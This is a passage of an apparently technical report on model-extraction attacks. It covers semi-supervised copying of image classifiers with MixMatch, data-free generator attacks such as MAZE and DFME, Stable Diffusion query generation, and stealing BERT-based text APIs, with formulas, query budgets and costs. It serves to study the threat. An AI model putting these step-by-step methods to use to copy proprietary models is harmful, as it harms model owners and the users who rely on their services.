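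Many semi-supervised methods assume, as this example does, that the boundary between two classes runs through a region with few samples. Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *MixMatch*, combined several ways of using that assumption. In each training step, their method takes a batch of labelled images and an equally large batch of unlabelled ones:

1. The attacker flips or crops each image at random, making one altered copy of each labelled image and two of each unlabelled image.
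2. The surrogate predicts class probabilities for both copies of an unlabelled image, and the attacker averages the two predictions.
3. The attacker sharpens the average, which raises the high probabilities and lowers the others. The result is the guessed label for both copies.
4. The attacker blends each image with another one picked at random from the two batches, and blends their labels in the same proportion.
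5. The attacker trains the surrogate on the sum of two losses, one for the labelled images and one for the unlabelled images.

For example, the surrogate might give one copy probabilities of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for cat, dog and deer, and the other (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The average is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Sharpening at temperature $T$ turns probabilities $p$ into

$$\text{Sharpen}(p,T)_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_{j} p_j^{1/T}}.$$

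Berthelot and colleagues used $T = 0.5$, which squares each probability. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing them by their sum, 0.38, gives about (0.66, 0.24, 0.11). Training on this guess makes the surrogate's predictions more confident and more consistent across the two copies of the image. Both effects push the decision boundary away from regions where the pool has many images.

The blending in step 4 takes a share $\mu$ of one image and $1-\mu$ of the other:

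$$x' = \mu x_1 + (1-\mu)x_2, \qquad p' = \mu p_1 + (1-\mu)p_2.$$

The share is random but always at least one half, so each blend stays closer to its first image. If the first image has the label (1, 0, 0), the second has the guess above and $\mu$ is 0.8, the blended label is about (0.93, 0.05, 0.02). Blending makes the surrogate less likely to memorise its few labelled examples.

With $X'$ and $U'$ for the blended labelled and unlabelled batches, $\ell$ for the cross-entropy and $K$ for the number of classes, the total loss is

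$$L = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{(x,p)\in X'}\ell(p,S(x)) \;+\; \gamma\,\frac{1}{K|U'|}\sum_{(u,q)\in U'}\|q-S(u)\|^2 .$$

The squared difference in the second term can't exceed 2, however wrong a guess is, whereas the cross-entropy has no upper limit. The weight $\gamma$ rises gradually to 75 on CIFAR-10, so the guesses have little effect early in training, when they are least accurate. An attacker uses the same formula with the victim's outputs as the labels.

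A second technique, the rotation loss, needs no guesses about classes. The attacker turns each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and a second output layer of the surrogate predicts which turn it was. If $R_j$ is the $j$-th turn and $r_j$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to it, the loss over $N$ images is

$$L_R = \frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{4} -\log r_j\big(R_j(x_i)\big).$$

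A surrogate that gives each of the four rotations a probability of one quarter has a loss of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. To do better on a picture of a dog, it has to detect features such as the positions of the head and legs, which also help it recognise dogs.

### 250 queries in place of 4,000

Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch to copy classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The victims had trained on the full training sets of 50,000 and 73,257 images. The attacker held the same images without labels and sent a few of them to the victim. For comparison, the researchers also trained surrogates on the queried images alone. The table gives accuracy followed by fidelity.

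| Victim (accuracy) | Training | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (95.75%) | Queried images only | 53.35% / 53.61% | 73.47% / 73.96% | 86.51% / 87.37% |
| CIFAR-10 (95.75%) | MixMatch | 87.98% / 88.79% | 90.63% / 91.39% | 93.29% / 93.99% |
| SVHN (97.36%) | Queried images only | 79.25% / 79.48% | 89.47% / 89.87% | 94.25% / 94.71% |
| SVHN (97.36%) | MixMatch | 95.82% / 96.38% | 96.87% / 97.45% | 97.07% / 97.61% |

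On both tasks, 250 queries with MixMatch gave a better copy than 4,000 without it. MixMatch's advantage shrank as the query budget grew, from almost 35 points to less than seven on CIFAR-10.

The victim's answers were little more useful here than a paid labeller's would have been. Berthelot and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with MixMatch on true labels and reached 88.92% accuracy with 250 labels and 93.76% with 4,000. Both results are slightly better than the attacker's with the victim's answers. At the $0.04 per image that Shafran and colleagues assume, 250 labels cost $10. The same number of queries would cost 25 cents at Amazon's rates, so the attacker would save $9.75 by querying the victim.

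The attack also works with hard labels. In *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)*, Sanyal, Hung and colleagues (2023) sent 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images to each of three victims they had deliberately undertrained, and used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Victim | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Large (DenseNet-161) | 92.00% | 87.13% |
| Medium (ResNet-101) | 88.98% | 78.48% |
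| Small (MobileNetV3-small) | 67.29% | 64.63% |

Sanyal and colleagues describe their medium and small victims as less than 80% accurate, so the copy of the medium one was at least nine points more accurate than the original. The one-number example may explain this. If the victim wrongly puts its boundary at 3, the unlabelled pictures still pull the surrogate's boundary towards the gap between 4 and 6. This helps an attacker who wants accuracy but not one who wants fidelity, because the surrogate doesn't reproduce the victim's mistakes.

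With so few labels, bad ones greatly reduce the copy's accuracy. In another test, the attacker queried a service that chose one of a dozen models of different quality to answer each query. The accuracy of the large victim's copy fell to 81.04%. It recovered to 91.35% when the attacker first used 411 of the 4,000 queries to learn how to word requests so that the large model would answer them.

### A victim that learned from a billion images

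Jagielski and colleagues ran a larger test against a model trained on a billion Instagram images. For 97.2% of ImageNet photographs, the right class was among the model's five most likely answers (its top-5 accuracy). The attacker held ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs and sent the victim 10% of them, about 130,000. The researchers used the rotation loss on the rest because it was then the best semi-supervised method for ImageNet. They trained surrogates with 50 and 200 layers, and trained the same networks on ImageNet's own labels for comparison.

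| Labels for 10% of the photographs | Top-5 accuracy, 50 layers | Top-5 accuracy, 200 layers |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's | 81.86% | 83.50% |
| ImageNet's, plus rotation loss | 82.27% | 85.10% |
| Victim's | 82.71% | 84.81% |
| Victim's, plus rotation loss | 82.76% | 86.17% |

For the larger surrogate, the victim's labels added 1.31 points and the rotation loss added another 1.36. But the rotation loss does not require a victim, and it added 1.60 points to the network trained on ImageNet's labels. The smaller surrogate gained almost nothing from combining the victim's labels with the rotation loss.

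Both surrogates did better with the victim's answers than with ImageNet's labels, and the gain was still about half a point when the attacker sent all 1.3 million photographs. If the victim only replaced paid labellers, its answers should have been no better, so this is evidence against the labelling-oracle view for victims that have seen far more data than the attacker. The evidence is weaker than it looks because ImageNet's labels name one class while the victim returned probabilities, and some of the gain may come from these soft labels rather than the Instagram images. The experiment did not include a victim trained on ImageNet alone, which would have separated the two explanations.

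Even the best copy was also much less accurate than the victim. Its top prediction was correct for 64.5% of test photographs, compared with 84.2% for the victim. Jagielski and colleagues count the attack as a success because the same network with the rotation loss reached only 62.5% when trained on ImageNet's labels.

The unlabelled photographs also did not replace many queries. Sending all of ImageNet to the victim instead of a tenth of it raised the larger surrogate's top-5 accuracy from 84.81% to 94.26%, and the extra queries would cost about $1,100 at Amazon's rates. Jagielski and colleagues expected better semi-supervised methods for ImageNet to improve the attack, and ran MixMatch on smaller images to test this.

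### The pool was the victim's training set

The attacker in the CIFAR-10 test sent 0.5% of the victim's training images but held all of them. MixMatch reduced the number of queries but not the amount of data the attacker needed. This is the strongest attacker possible by Shafran and colleagues' measure, which is the share of the original data the attacker holds. Their own attacker held 10% of the training set and reached 79.21% after sending every image it had. The MixMatch attacker did better with a twentieth of the queries, but it had ten times as many images.

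Jagielski and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that a thief often wants the model in order to label data the thief already has. This is true of the clinic with thousands of unlabelled scans, but not of someone who would have to collect the pool first and who pays only a tenth of a cent per extra query.

The count of 250 also omits the labels needed for tuning. Following earlier work, Berthelot and colleagues used 5,000 labelled examples to choose training settings. They found that most settings carry over between datasets, but two, including $\gamma$, still needed adjusting. An attacker copying a CIFAR-10 classifier can look up values that work, but none are published for a private task, and checking a few candidates reliably could take more queries than the attack itself.

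Public pretrained weights can replace part of the unlabelled pool. Oliynyk and colleagues started a ResNet-18 surrogate from ImageNet weights and reached 82.3% with 1,000 original images, hard labels and no unlabelled pool. That is about halfway between the results Jagielski and colleagues got at the same budget, which were 73.47% without MixMatch and 90.63% with it. The comparison is only approximate because the networks and the victims' answers differed.

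A recent attack on graph neural networks needs even fewer queries but relies on the same assumption about data. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using the attributes of each node and its neighbours. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025), the attacker obtains an encoder without any queries and uses it to sort the unlabelled nodes into one cluster per available query. The attacker sends the victim one node from near the centre of each cluster, then trains a small classifier on the encoder's features and the victim's hard labels. On the Physics dataset, the attack reached 91% accuracy with 100 queries. The best earlier attack needed about 5,000, as well as access to the victim's internal features.

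The unlabelled nodes contribute less to this attack than to MixMatch. When the victim has to classify nodes outside its training graph, Podhajski and colleagues give the encoder random weights and never train it, so the attacker uses the unlabelled nodes only to choose queries. This works because an untrained graph network already combines information from neighbouring nodes in a useful way. Earlier research they cite found 93.7% accuracy on Physics with a random encoder and 95.7% with a trained one. Training matters more when the victim works on one fixed graph, and in that setting the attacker trains the encoder on the unlabelled nodes. On the citation graph Cora, accuracy was 69.3% with a random encoder and 82.3% with a trained one.

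### What an unrelated pool does to the training

In the one-number example, the attacker found the boundary because the pool had no pictures between 4 and 6. If the pool also contained teapots that fell between 4 and 6, the gap would disappear. MixMatch would still guess "cat" or "dog" for every teapot and train the surrogate to be confident in that guess.

Roy and Etemad (2024), in *Scaling Up Semi-supervised Learning with Unconstrained Unlabelled Data*, measured the effect in ordinary learning, with no victim. Their labelled images came from CIFAR-10 or SVHN, and their unlabelled pool was about 130,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They tested 13 existing methods, including MixMatch, and a new one, UnMixMatch.

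| Labelled images | No pool | MixMatch | UnMixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 43.33% | 58.24% | 68.72% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 83.76% | 84.59% | 89.58% |
| SVHN, 250 | 75.42% | 77.65% | 80.78% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 87.74% | 89.95% | 91.03% |

With 250 labels, MixMatch added 15 points on CIFAR-10 and two on SVHN when the unlabelled pool came from ImageNet. It added 35 and 17 in the attacks by Jagielski and colleagues, where the pool was the victim's training set. The studies trained their networks differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. The gain fell proportionally more on SVHN, perhaps because ImageNet has many animals and vehicles but few house numbers.

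UnMixMatch does better because it relies less on guessed classes. It trains the network to give similar features to two altered copies of one photograph and different features to different photographs, and it adds the rotation loss. Neither requires the photograph to belong to a known class. With only 40 labelled CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 47.93%. It fell to 41.83% without the rotation loss and rose to 53.54% when all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs replaced the original pool, so accuracy increases only slowly with the size of an unrelated pool.

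An unlabelled pool that is only partly relevant can make the model worse. In another test, Roy and Etemad labelled 50 images from each of CIFAR-10's six animal classes and used an unlabelled pool that contained the four vehicle classes as well as the animals. FixMatch, a relative of MixMatch that trains only on confident guesses, scored 56.8%, while training on the labelled images alone scored 64.3%. With 400 labels per class, FixMatch scored 83.7%, higher than the 80.0% from labelled images alone. A version of UnMixMatch adapted to such pools reached 95.7% with 50 labels per class.

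A small mismatch between the labelled and unlabelled data matters less. The unlabelled images in STL-10 come from a slightly different distribution than the labelled ones, but Berthelot and colleagues still halved the error rate of earlier methods on that dataset.

These experiments all give the learner correctly labelled images from the task itself. An attacker who has only unrelated photographs must also use them to query the victim, so both the labelled and unlabelled training data come from the wrong distribution.

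### Attacks with other pools

*Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) attacked four classifiers that returned hard labels. The attacker could send each one 30,000 queries from ImageNet, a tenth of them for validation. The attacker trained five different networks, all starting from ImageNet weights, and in each round sent the photographs on which the networks disagreed most. When the budget ran out, the attacker selected the remaining photographs on which all five networks agreed with at least 90% confidence and whose predicted labels stayed almost unchanged when the picture was flipped. The attacker then trained the networks on these as well.

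| Victim's task | One network, random queries | Five networks, selected queries | After training on unsent photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.64% | 82.93% | 83.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.00% | 47.86% | 49.90% |
| Everyday objects | 59.01% | 64.75% | 62.57% |
| Bird species | 33.78% | 33.32% | 30.79% |

The 83.06% on CIFAR-10 is a good score for hard labels and an unrelated pool, but the unsent photographs contributed only 0.13 points of it. The attacker kept at most 100 of them per class, or 1,000 in total for CIFAR-10, compared with 27,000 labelled ones, so they probably had little effect. Pretrained weights contributed more; EfficientNet, one of the five networks, reached 87.61% on its own. Jindal and colleagues attribute the result for the object classifier to class imbalance. The networks made confident predictions for a few common classes, so most of the extra photographs came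 from those classes, and the networks lost some of what they had learned about the others.

*Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, by Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), comes closer to a direct test. It notes that Jagielski and colleagues left open whether unlabelled data help when the pool differs from the victim's data, and proposes an attack called QueryWise for that case. The attacker first trains an "anchor" network on 5,000 hard-label answers from the victim. The surrogate then trains on the same answers and on images never sent to the victim, using only those on which the anchor is more than 95% confident. The targets for these images are soft labels, half from the anchor and half from a running average of the surrogate's past weights. Because the average changes slowly, it keeps the surrogate from following its latest errors. The attack also corrects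 for classes that rarely appear in the victim's answers.

| Victim's task | Random queries | With QueryWise | k-center queries | With QueryWise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.89% | 73.07% | 68.02% | 74.85% |
| House numbers | 67.54% | 70.83% | 72.78% | 76.58% |
| Everyday objects | 39.77% | 45.19% | 44.66% | 50.48% |
| Indoor scenes | 33.36% | 36.12% | 40.37% | 42.24% |
| Bird species | 14.74% | 14.67% | 18.57% | 20.21% |

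Unsent images can help when the pool differs from the victim's data, and here they added up to seven points. The gain was smallest for birds, where the anchor was right about one time in six, so its guesses were presumably poor.

The results of Black-Box Dissector, an older attack that also trains on guessed labels, depend heavily on the starting point. Jindal and colleagues found that it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 75.64% to 80.47% with 30,000 queries. With 5,000 queries, Raj and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 65.89% to 47.04%.

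The medical tests used pools from the victim's domain. One victim diagnosed gallbladder cancer from ultrasound images with 90.16% accuracy, and the attacker had 15,800 frames from 64 public ultrasound videos. With random queries, QueryWise raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 surrogate from 66.39% to 71.31%, while FixMatch lowered it to 65.57%. All accuracies on this task are multiples of 1/122, which suggests a test set of 122 images. If so, the surrogate classified six more images correctly with QueryWise and one fewer with FixMatch. The change in fidelity with k-center queries, from 68.85% to 80.33%, is harder to attribute to chance. On a second task, recognising COVID-19 in lung ultrasound, QueryWise lowered accuracy from 65.97% to 63.87%, and the surrogate detected fewer of the COVID-19 cases.

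For everyday photographs, better queries help more than unsent images from a poor pool. With 5,000 queries, QueryWise scored at most 74.85% on CIFAR-10, while Oliynyk and colleagues got 82.2% from in-domain photographs alone.

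## Generating queries without real data

An attacker with no real photographs can train a network to generate images and send them to the victim model. Such attacks usually take millions of queries, which gives a sense of how many queries real photographs save. Two attacks from 2020, MAZE and DFME (data-free model extraction, proposed by Truong and colleagues), set the pattern for later ones. Both need a victim that returns soft labels.

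### Two networks with opposite aims

The attacker uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image, and trains it alongside the surrogate in rounds:

1. The attacker sends a batch of generated images to the victim and adjusts the generator so that victim and surrogate disagree more on its images.
2. The attacker sends several new batches and trains the surrogate to match the victim's answers.
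3. In MAZE, the attacker also retrains the surrogate on images from earlier rounds, which costs no queries and raised accuracy by 7.3% on average.

With $d$ as the measure of disagreement, the objective is

$$\min_{S}\;\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,d\big(V(G(z)),\,S(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The set-up resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks also train against each other. An ordinary GAN learns to imitate a fixed collection of real images, whereas this generator has to keep changing what it produces, because an image stops being useful once the surrogate has learned the victim's output for it. Unlike Jacobian-based augmentation, the method needs no seed images, and the images it generates need not be recognizable. MAZE's images, for example, have no clear foreground or background.

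### Paying for a gradient

The attacker trains the surrogate in the usual way. To train the generator, the attacker also needs to know how the disagreement changes with each pixel, which depends partly on the victim's hidden weights.

Both attacks estimate this by trial. The attacker sends an image, sends it again with a tiny change in a random direction, and compares the disagreement before and after. Let $f(x)$ be the disagreement on image $x$, $n$ the number of values in the image, $u_1,\dots,u_m$ random directions of length 1, and $\varepsilon$ a small step, which is 0.001 in both papers. The estimated gradient is

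$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} n\,\frac{f(x+\varepsilon u_i)-f(x)}{\varepsilon}\,u_i .$$

Because the attacker knows the generator's weights, standard training methods can then use the estimate for the pixels to calculate the effect of each weight. Estimating those effects directly would take far more queries, because a generator has millions of weights and a CIFAR-10 image has only 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values.

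Suppose an image has two pixels and the true gradient is (3, 1). A step in the direction (0.6, 0.8) raises the disagreement at a rate of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the estimate is 2 × 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16). The estimate puts too much weight on the second pixel, but a small step along it still increases the disagreement.

In its default settings, *MAZE* uses batches of 128 images, ten directions, and five surrogate batches for each generator batch. An image in the generator's batch costs 11 queries, one for the image itself and ten for its altered copies. An image in a surrogate batch costs one. Each round therefore takes

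$$128\times(11+5) = 2{,}048$$

queries, and a budget of 30 million pays for about 14,600 rounds. Changing every pixel value separately would give a nearly exact gradient but cost 3,073 queries per image, and the same budget would pay for only 76 rounds.

With ten directions, only 5/16 of the queries, or 31%, train the surrogate. With one direction the share rises to 71%, but the estimate becomes almost perpendicular to the true gradient. Truong and colleagues found the one-direction estimate good enough. They reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about 10 million queries using one direction and needed 20 million using ten. The estimate does have to point uphill, because when they reversed its sign at random half the time, the surrogate never got beyond 20%. *MAZE* reports the opposite result on CIFAR-10, where going from ten directions to one made the surrogate worse.

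The 31% of MAZE's query budget not used for estimating gradients still amounts to 9.4 million labelled images, 188 times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set contains. *MAZE* reports that giving the attacker the victim's exact gradients raised accuracy by 3.8% on average at smaller budgets and hardly at all at 30 million queries.

### Results, and trouble repeating them

| Task | Attack | Queries | Victim | Surrogate |
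|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 30 million | 95.5% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAZE | 30 million | 92.26% | 89.85% |
| House numbers | DFME | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| House numbers | MAZE | 30 million | 95.25% | 94.32% |
| Traffic signs | MAZE | 30 million | 97.43% | 88.31% |
| Clothing | MAZE | 30 million | 91.04% | 82.9% |

MAZE's surrogates started from random weights, so they did not benefit from real photographs even indirectly, through pretraining. They show that training on the victim's answers alone can give a surrogate most of what the victim learned. In the same study, surrogates trained on random noise did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10.

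Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the CIFAR-10 scores. Truong and colleagues reimplemented MAZE, whose developers declined to share their code, and got 45.6% with 20 million queries. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, ran DFME with the same number of queries and got 40.6% against one victim and 31.2% against a larger one.

Small choices in training may explain part of this. DFME measures disagreement by summing the absolute differences between the two models' logits. The victim returns only probabilities, so the attacker takes their logarithms and subtracts the mean, which works because a network's logits average close to zero. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, become 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. Without the subtraction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.1% to 73.2%. When the logit differences were replaced with the measure MAZE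 uses, which is related to cross-entropy, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 76.7%, probably because its gradient shrinks as the surrogate improves.

Truong and colleagues warn that results can be sensitive to such settings and that their budgets leave out the queries used for tuning. Tuning is also harder for a real attacker, who can check the copy only on generated images and may badly overestimate how good it is, as with the Stable Diffusion pictures described earlier.

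### What 100 photographs save

The *MAZE* researchers also tested an attacker with 100 random images from the victim's training set. This variant, MAZE-PD (for "partial data"), adds a third network, the critic, which learns to give real images higher scores than generated ones. The attacker then trains the generator to minimise

$$L_G = -\,d\big(V(x),S(x)\big) - \lambda\,C(x), \qquad x = G(z),$$

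where $C(x)$ is the critic's score and $\lambda$ is 10. The first term rewards disagreement, as before, and the second rewards resemblance to the 100 photographs. Training the critic uses no queries. Some of the resulting pictures look like a car, a garment or the digit 8.

The next table gives the smallest tested budget at which the surrogate reached 0.90 of the victim's accuracy.

| Task | No real images | 100 real images | Reported reduction |
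|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 10 million | 3 times |
| Traffic signs | 30 million | 1.25 million | 24 times |
| House numbers | 1.25 million | 0.625 million | 2 times |
| Clothing | over 30 million | 2.5 million | over 12 times |

(For house numbers the paper prints 0.675 million, which is not among its tested budgets. Its clothing entry also conflicts with its main results, where MAZE reached 0.91 with 30 million queries.)

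The reductions are approximate because the researchers tried only seven query budgets. On CIFAR-10, MAZE passed 0.90 between 20 and 30 million queries and MAZE-PD between 5 and 10 million, so the reduction is between twofold and sixfold. For traffic signs, it is between 16-fold and 48-fold.

Even so, this is the most direct measurement of how many queries a few real samples save. If the CIFAR-10 figures are right, 100 photographs replaced 20 million queries, or 200,000 each. At Amazon's rates, 30 million queries in a month cost $19,200 and 10 million cost $7,200, so each photograph saved $120.

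More photographs save far more. The simplest attack by Jagielski and colleagues, described earlier, also reached about 0.90 on CIFAR-10:

| Original images held | Queries to reach about 0.90 of the victim's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million |
| 100 | 10 million |
| 4,000 | 4,000 |

The last row comes from a different study with different networks, but differences in training can't plausibly account for a factor of 2,500. A hundred photographs can make the generator's pictures more realistic, but they contain few of the variations that the surrogate has to learn. Even so, MAZE-PD's copies reached 0.97 to 1.0 of the victim's accuracy at the largest budget, while Jacobian-based augmentation with the same 100 seeds stayed below 0.30 on three of the four tasks.

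### When the victim returns only the top class

Hard labels undermine the gradient estimate because the victim almost always returns the same top class for copies of an input altered by 0.001. *MAZE* itself suggests hard labels as a defence, but says they would make the attack harder but not impossible.

*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* cites an earlier attack that needed 4 billion queries when the attacker had no real data and the victim returned only labels. Its own attack, DFMS-HL, needs about 8 million on CIFAR-10 because it never estimates the victim's gradient. The attacker trains the generator against the surrogate, whose gradient can be computed directly, and queries the victim only for labels.

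Without the victim's guidance, the generator could settle on images of one or two classes. DFMS-HL counters this with a loss based on $\alpha_j$, the average probability that the surrogate gives class $j$ over a batch:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\alpha_j\log\alpha_j .$$

The loss is 0 if the surrogate is certain that every image shows a frog, and $-\log 10 \approx -2.30$ if its predictions cover ten classes evenly, so minimising it pushes the generator towards variety. A second loss keeps the images close to a set of unrelated photographs or, if the attacker has none, to computer-drawn shapes on plain backgrounds. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) objects that even the drawn shapes break the data-free setting, which seems too strict, since anyone can draw them without collecting data.

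DFMS-HL's copies were about as accurate as those of MAZE and DFME, which receive probabilities, and a soft-label version of DFMS beat those two attacks by around 3%. Hard labels thus seem to reduce this method's accuracy only slightly, though they would make a method that depends on the victim's gradient much less effective.

### Attempts to lower the count

Later methods mostly still use the surrogate's gradient, which requires no queries to the victim, and try to learn more from each query. *IDEAL* (2022) trains the generator entirely on the surrogate and sends each finished image to the victim once. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, it reached 65.2% on CIFAR-10 with 250,000 queries, but only 19.1% on CIFAR-100 with 300,000.

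*CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses several generators, so that one can supply classes another underrepresents. It generates more images than it needs, then queries the victim with an equal number from each predicted class, preferring those on which two surrogates disagree most. The attack matched the final accuracy of earlier attacks with up to 75.7% fewer queries. In its hard-label setting, the attacker doesn't know how many classes the victim has, and adds an output to the surrogate whenever a new label appears.

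Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SCME*, aim for variety within each class as well as between classes. For a batch of generated images, let $h_i$ be the surrogate's features for image $i$. Their "self-contrastive" loss is

$$L_{\text{intra}} = \log\sum_{i\neq j} \exp\big(\text{sim}(h_i,h_j)\big),$$

where sim measures how alike two sets of features are. The loss is high when the batch contains near-copies, so ten pictures of the same frog score badly even if the batch also covers every other class. Before querying, the attacker blends random pairs of images, as MixMatch does, to get inputs nearer the victim's boundaries.

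SCME used at most 100,000 queries on CIFAR-10, but Liu and colleagues report only how often adversarial examples fooled the victim, so its results can't be compared with DFME's. With hard labels, about 91% of the examples caused some error, and 14% to 17% produced the class the attacker chose. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 10% of the examples would produce the chosen class, so the surrogate gave the attacker little control over which wrong class the victim predicted.

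Query budgets can still be large. On CIFAR-10, *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) uses 10 million queries for its own attack and 30 million for DFME. Another way to reduce the number of queries, according to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), is to generate images near the victim's decision boundaries and reuse them in training.

### Going back to real photographs

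Zhu and colleagues' attack, E3, sends the victim ImageNet photographs instead of generated images. It samples a category more often the closer its name is to the victim's class names. To measure closeness, the attacker uses a language model to turn each name into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Choosing categories this way requires no queries to the victim.

With 100,000 queries and soft labels, E3 trained a surrogate that reached 94.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the victim's 94.97%. Zhu and colleagues classify the attack as data-free because the attacker has no images from the victim's distribution. Under this report's definitions, it relies on unrelated data, although some of that data is close to in-domain.

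The class names contributed little, since choosing ImageNet photographs at random lowered accuracy by only 0.37 points. Much of the gain over earlier attacks came from training, especially from flattening the victim's output probabilities. The attacker does this with MixMatch's sharpening formula, set to a temperature above 1. At a temperature of 10, probabilities of 98%, 1.5% and 0.5% become 44%, 29% and 26%, so the smaller ones have more influence on the surrogate's training. E3 used a temperature of 1,000 in this test.

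### Is a web-trained generator "no data"?

Public image generators can let an attacker skip the costly early rounds. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a" followed by each class name and made 200,000 pictures per dataset. They trained a surrogate on the pictures, using the class named in each prompt as the label, then queried the victim with some of the pictures and trained the surrogate further.

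| CIFAR-10 surrogate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No queries | 80.6% |
| 5,000 queries, hard labels | 81.5% |
| 200,000 queries, hard labels | 87.9% |
| 5,000 queries, soft labels | 88.8% |

With 5,000 hard labels from the victim, the surrogate scored less than a percentage point higher than a classifier the attacker could have built without the victim. When Shi and colleagues left out the training on prompts, the score fell to 47.9%. The result is therefore better evidence about Stable Diffusion than about model theft, at least until the victim returns probabilities or answers many more queries. Some of the soft-label gains are also puzzling. On one ImageNet subset, the surrogate scored 73.6% with 30 hard labels and 83.6% with 30 soft ones, a large difference for so few answers.

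The paper's comparison with older attacks is also unbalanced. DFME and MAZE scored about 11% with 5,000 queries, but that is enough for fewer than three of MAZE's usual rounds.

*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) uses the victim's answers to guide what Stable Diffusion generates. The generator builds each picture from 16,384 internal numbers, and the attacker searches a small random slice of them for pictures on which the victim's answer has high entropy. The attacker then makes slight variants of each picture found and sends those to the victim too. On CIFAR-10 with hard labels, fidelity was 41.5% after 2,000 queries, 68.9% after 10,000 and 83.1% after 100,000. Thesia and Suthar do not explain how the search works with hard labels, where every answer names one class and so always has zero entropy.

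They report that DiMEx beats DFME at the two smaller budgets and loses to it at the largest, 83.1% to 85.2%. But their DFME scores are hard to believe, because they report 62.3% after 10,000 queries, while Zhu and colleagues could not get DFME past 41% with 20 million. Steering may also not be worth the effort. Oliynyk and colleagues got 73.4% fidelity from 10,000 randomly chosen Stable Diffusion images, though with a pretrained surrogate.

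Such an attacker has "no data" in the sense that none of the queries is a real photograph and the attacker never has to collect any. But the phrase is misleading about what the attack requires, because the generator was trained on real pictures. The attacker also has to know the class names, which *CaBaGE* does not require.

The distinction matters most for private data. Thesia and Suthar motivate their attack with fields such as medical imaging, where no similar public images exist, but their five test sets contain house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects, all common on the web. A generator that has seen few scans of a rare disease may produce such scans no better than DFME's generator does at the start of training, and the attacker would again have to pay for millions of queries. DFME and MAZE were not tested on such scans either.

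## Choosing text and prompts for language models

An attacker can query a text model with random sequences of words, which don't require training a generator. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues tried this on classifiers and question-answering systems in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), and it worked much better than random noise had worked on image models. Later attackers targeted chatbots. Because chatbots write long answers on any subject, an attacker has to decide which abilities to copy before choosing queries.

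### Random words and Wikipedia sentences

The victims were versions of BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words and released to the public. An owner adds a small output layer to BERT and trains the whole network further on labelled examples of one task. The attacker started from the same public weights and attacked four tasks:

- SST2, in which the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative
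- MNLI, the task of comparing two sentences that Shafran and colleagues also used
- SQuAD, in which the model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph
- BoolQ, in which the model answers a yes-or-no question about a paragraph.

The attacker used either real Wikipedia text or words picked at random from Wikipedia's vocabulary. For film reviews, each query was one sentence of this text. The other tasks need two related texts, so the attacker built one from the other. For MNLI, the second sentence was a copy of the first with three words replaced by random ones. For SQuAD and BoolQ, the question was an opening such as "what" or "does" followed by random words from the paragraph. A paragraph about a bridge might produce "What river the opened 1932 of?", and the victim model would still return some words from the paragraph as its answer.

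Each attacker sent as many queries as the victim had training examples. The SQuAD scores measure how much the words in the given answer overlap with those in the correct one. Krishna and colleagues estimated the costs from Google's prices at the time.

| Task | Queries | Victim | Random words | Wikipedia text | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | $62 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | $388 |
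| SQuAD | 87,599 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | $115 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 76.1% | failed | 66.8% | $5 |

The BoolQ copy is worse than its accuracy suggests, because a model that always gave the more common answer would score 62.1%. Its accuracy rose to 72.7% with 50 times as many Wikipedia queries, which cost about $516.

Returning only hard labels, without probabilities, did little to protect these victim models. Copies of the three classifiers made with Wikipedia text lost at most 0.8 points, probably because a hard label leaves out little information when there are only two or three classes.

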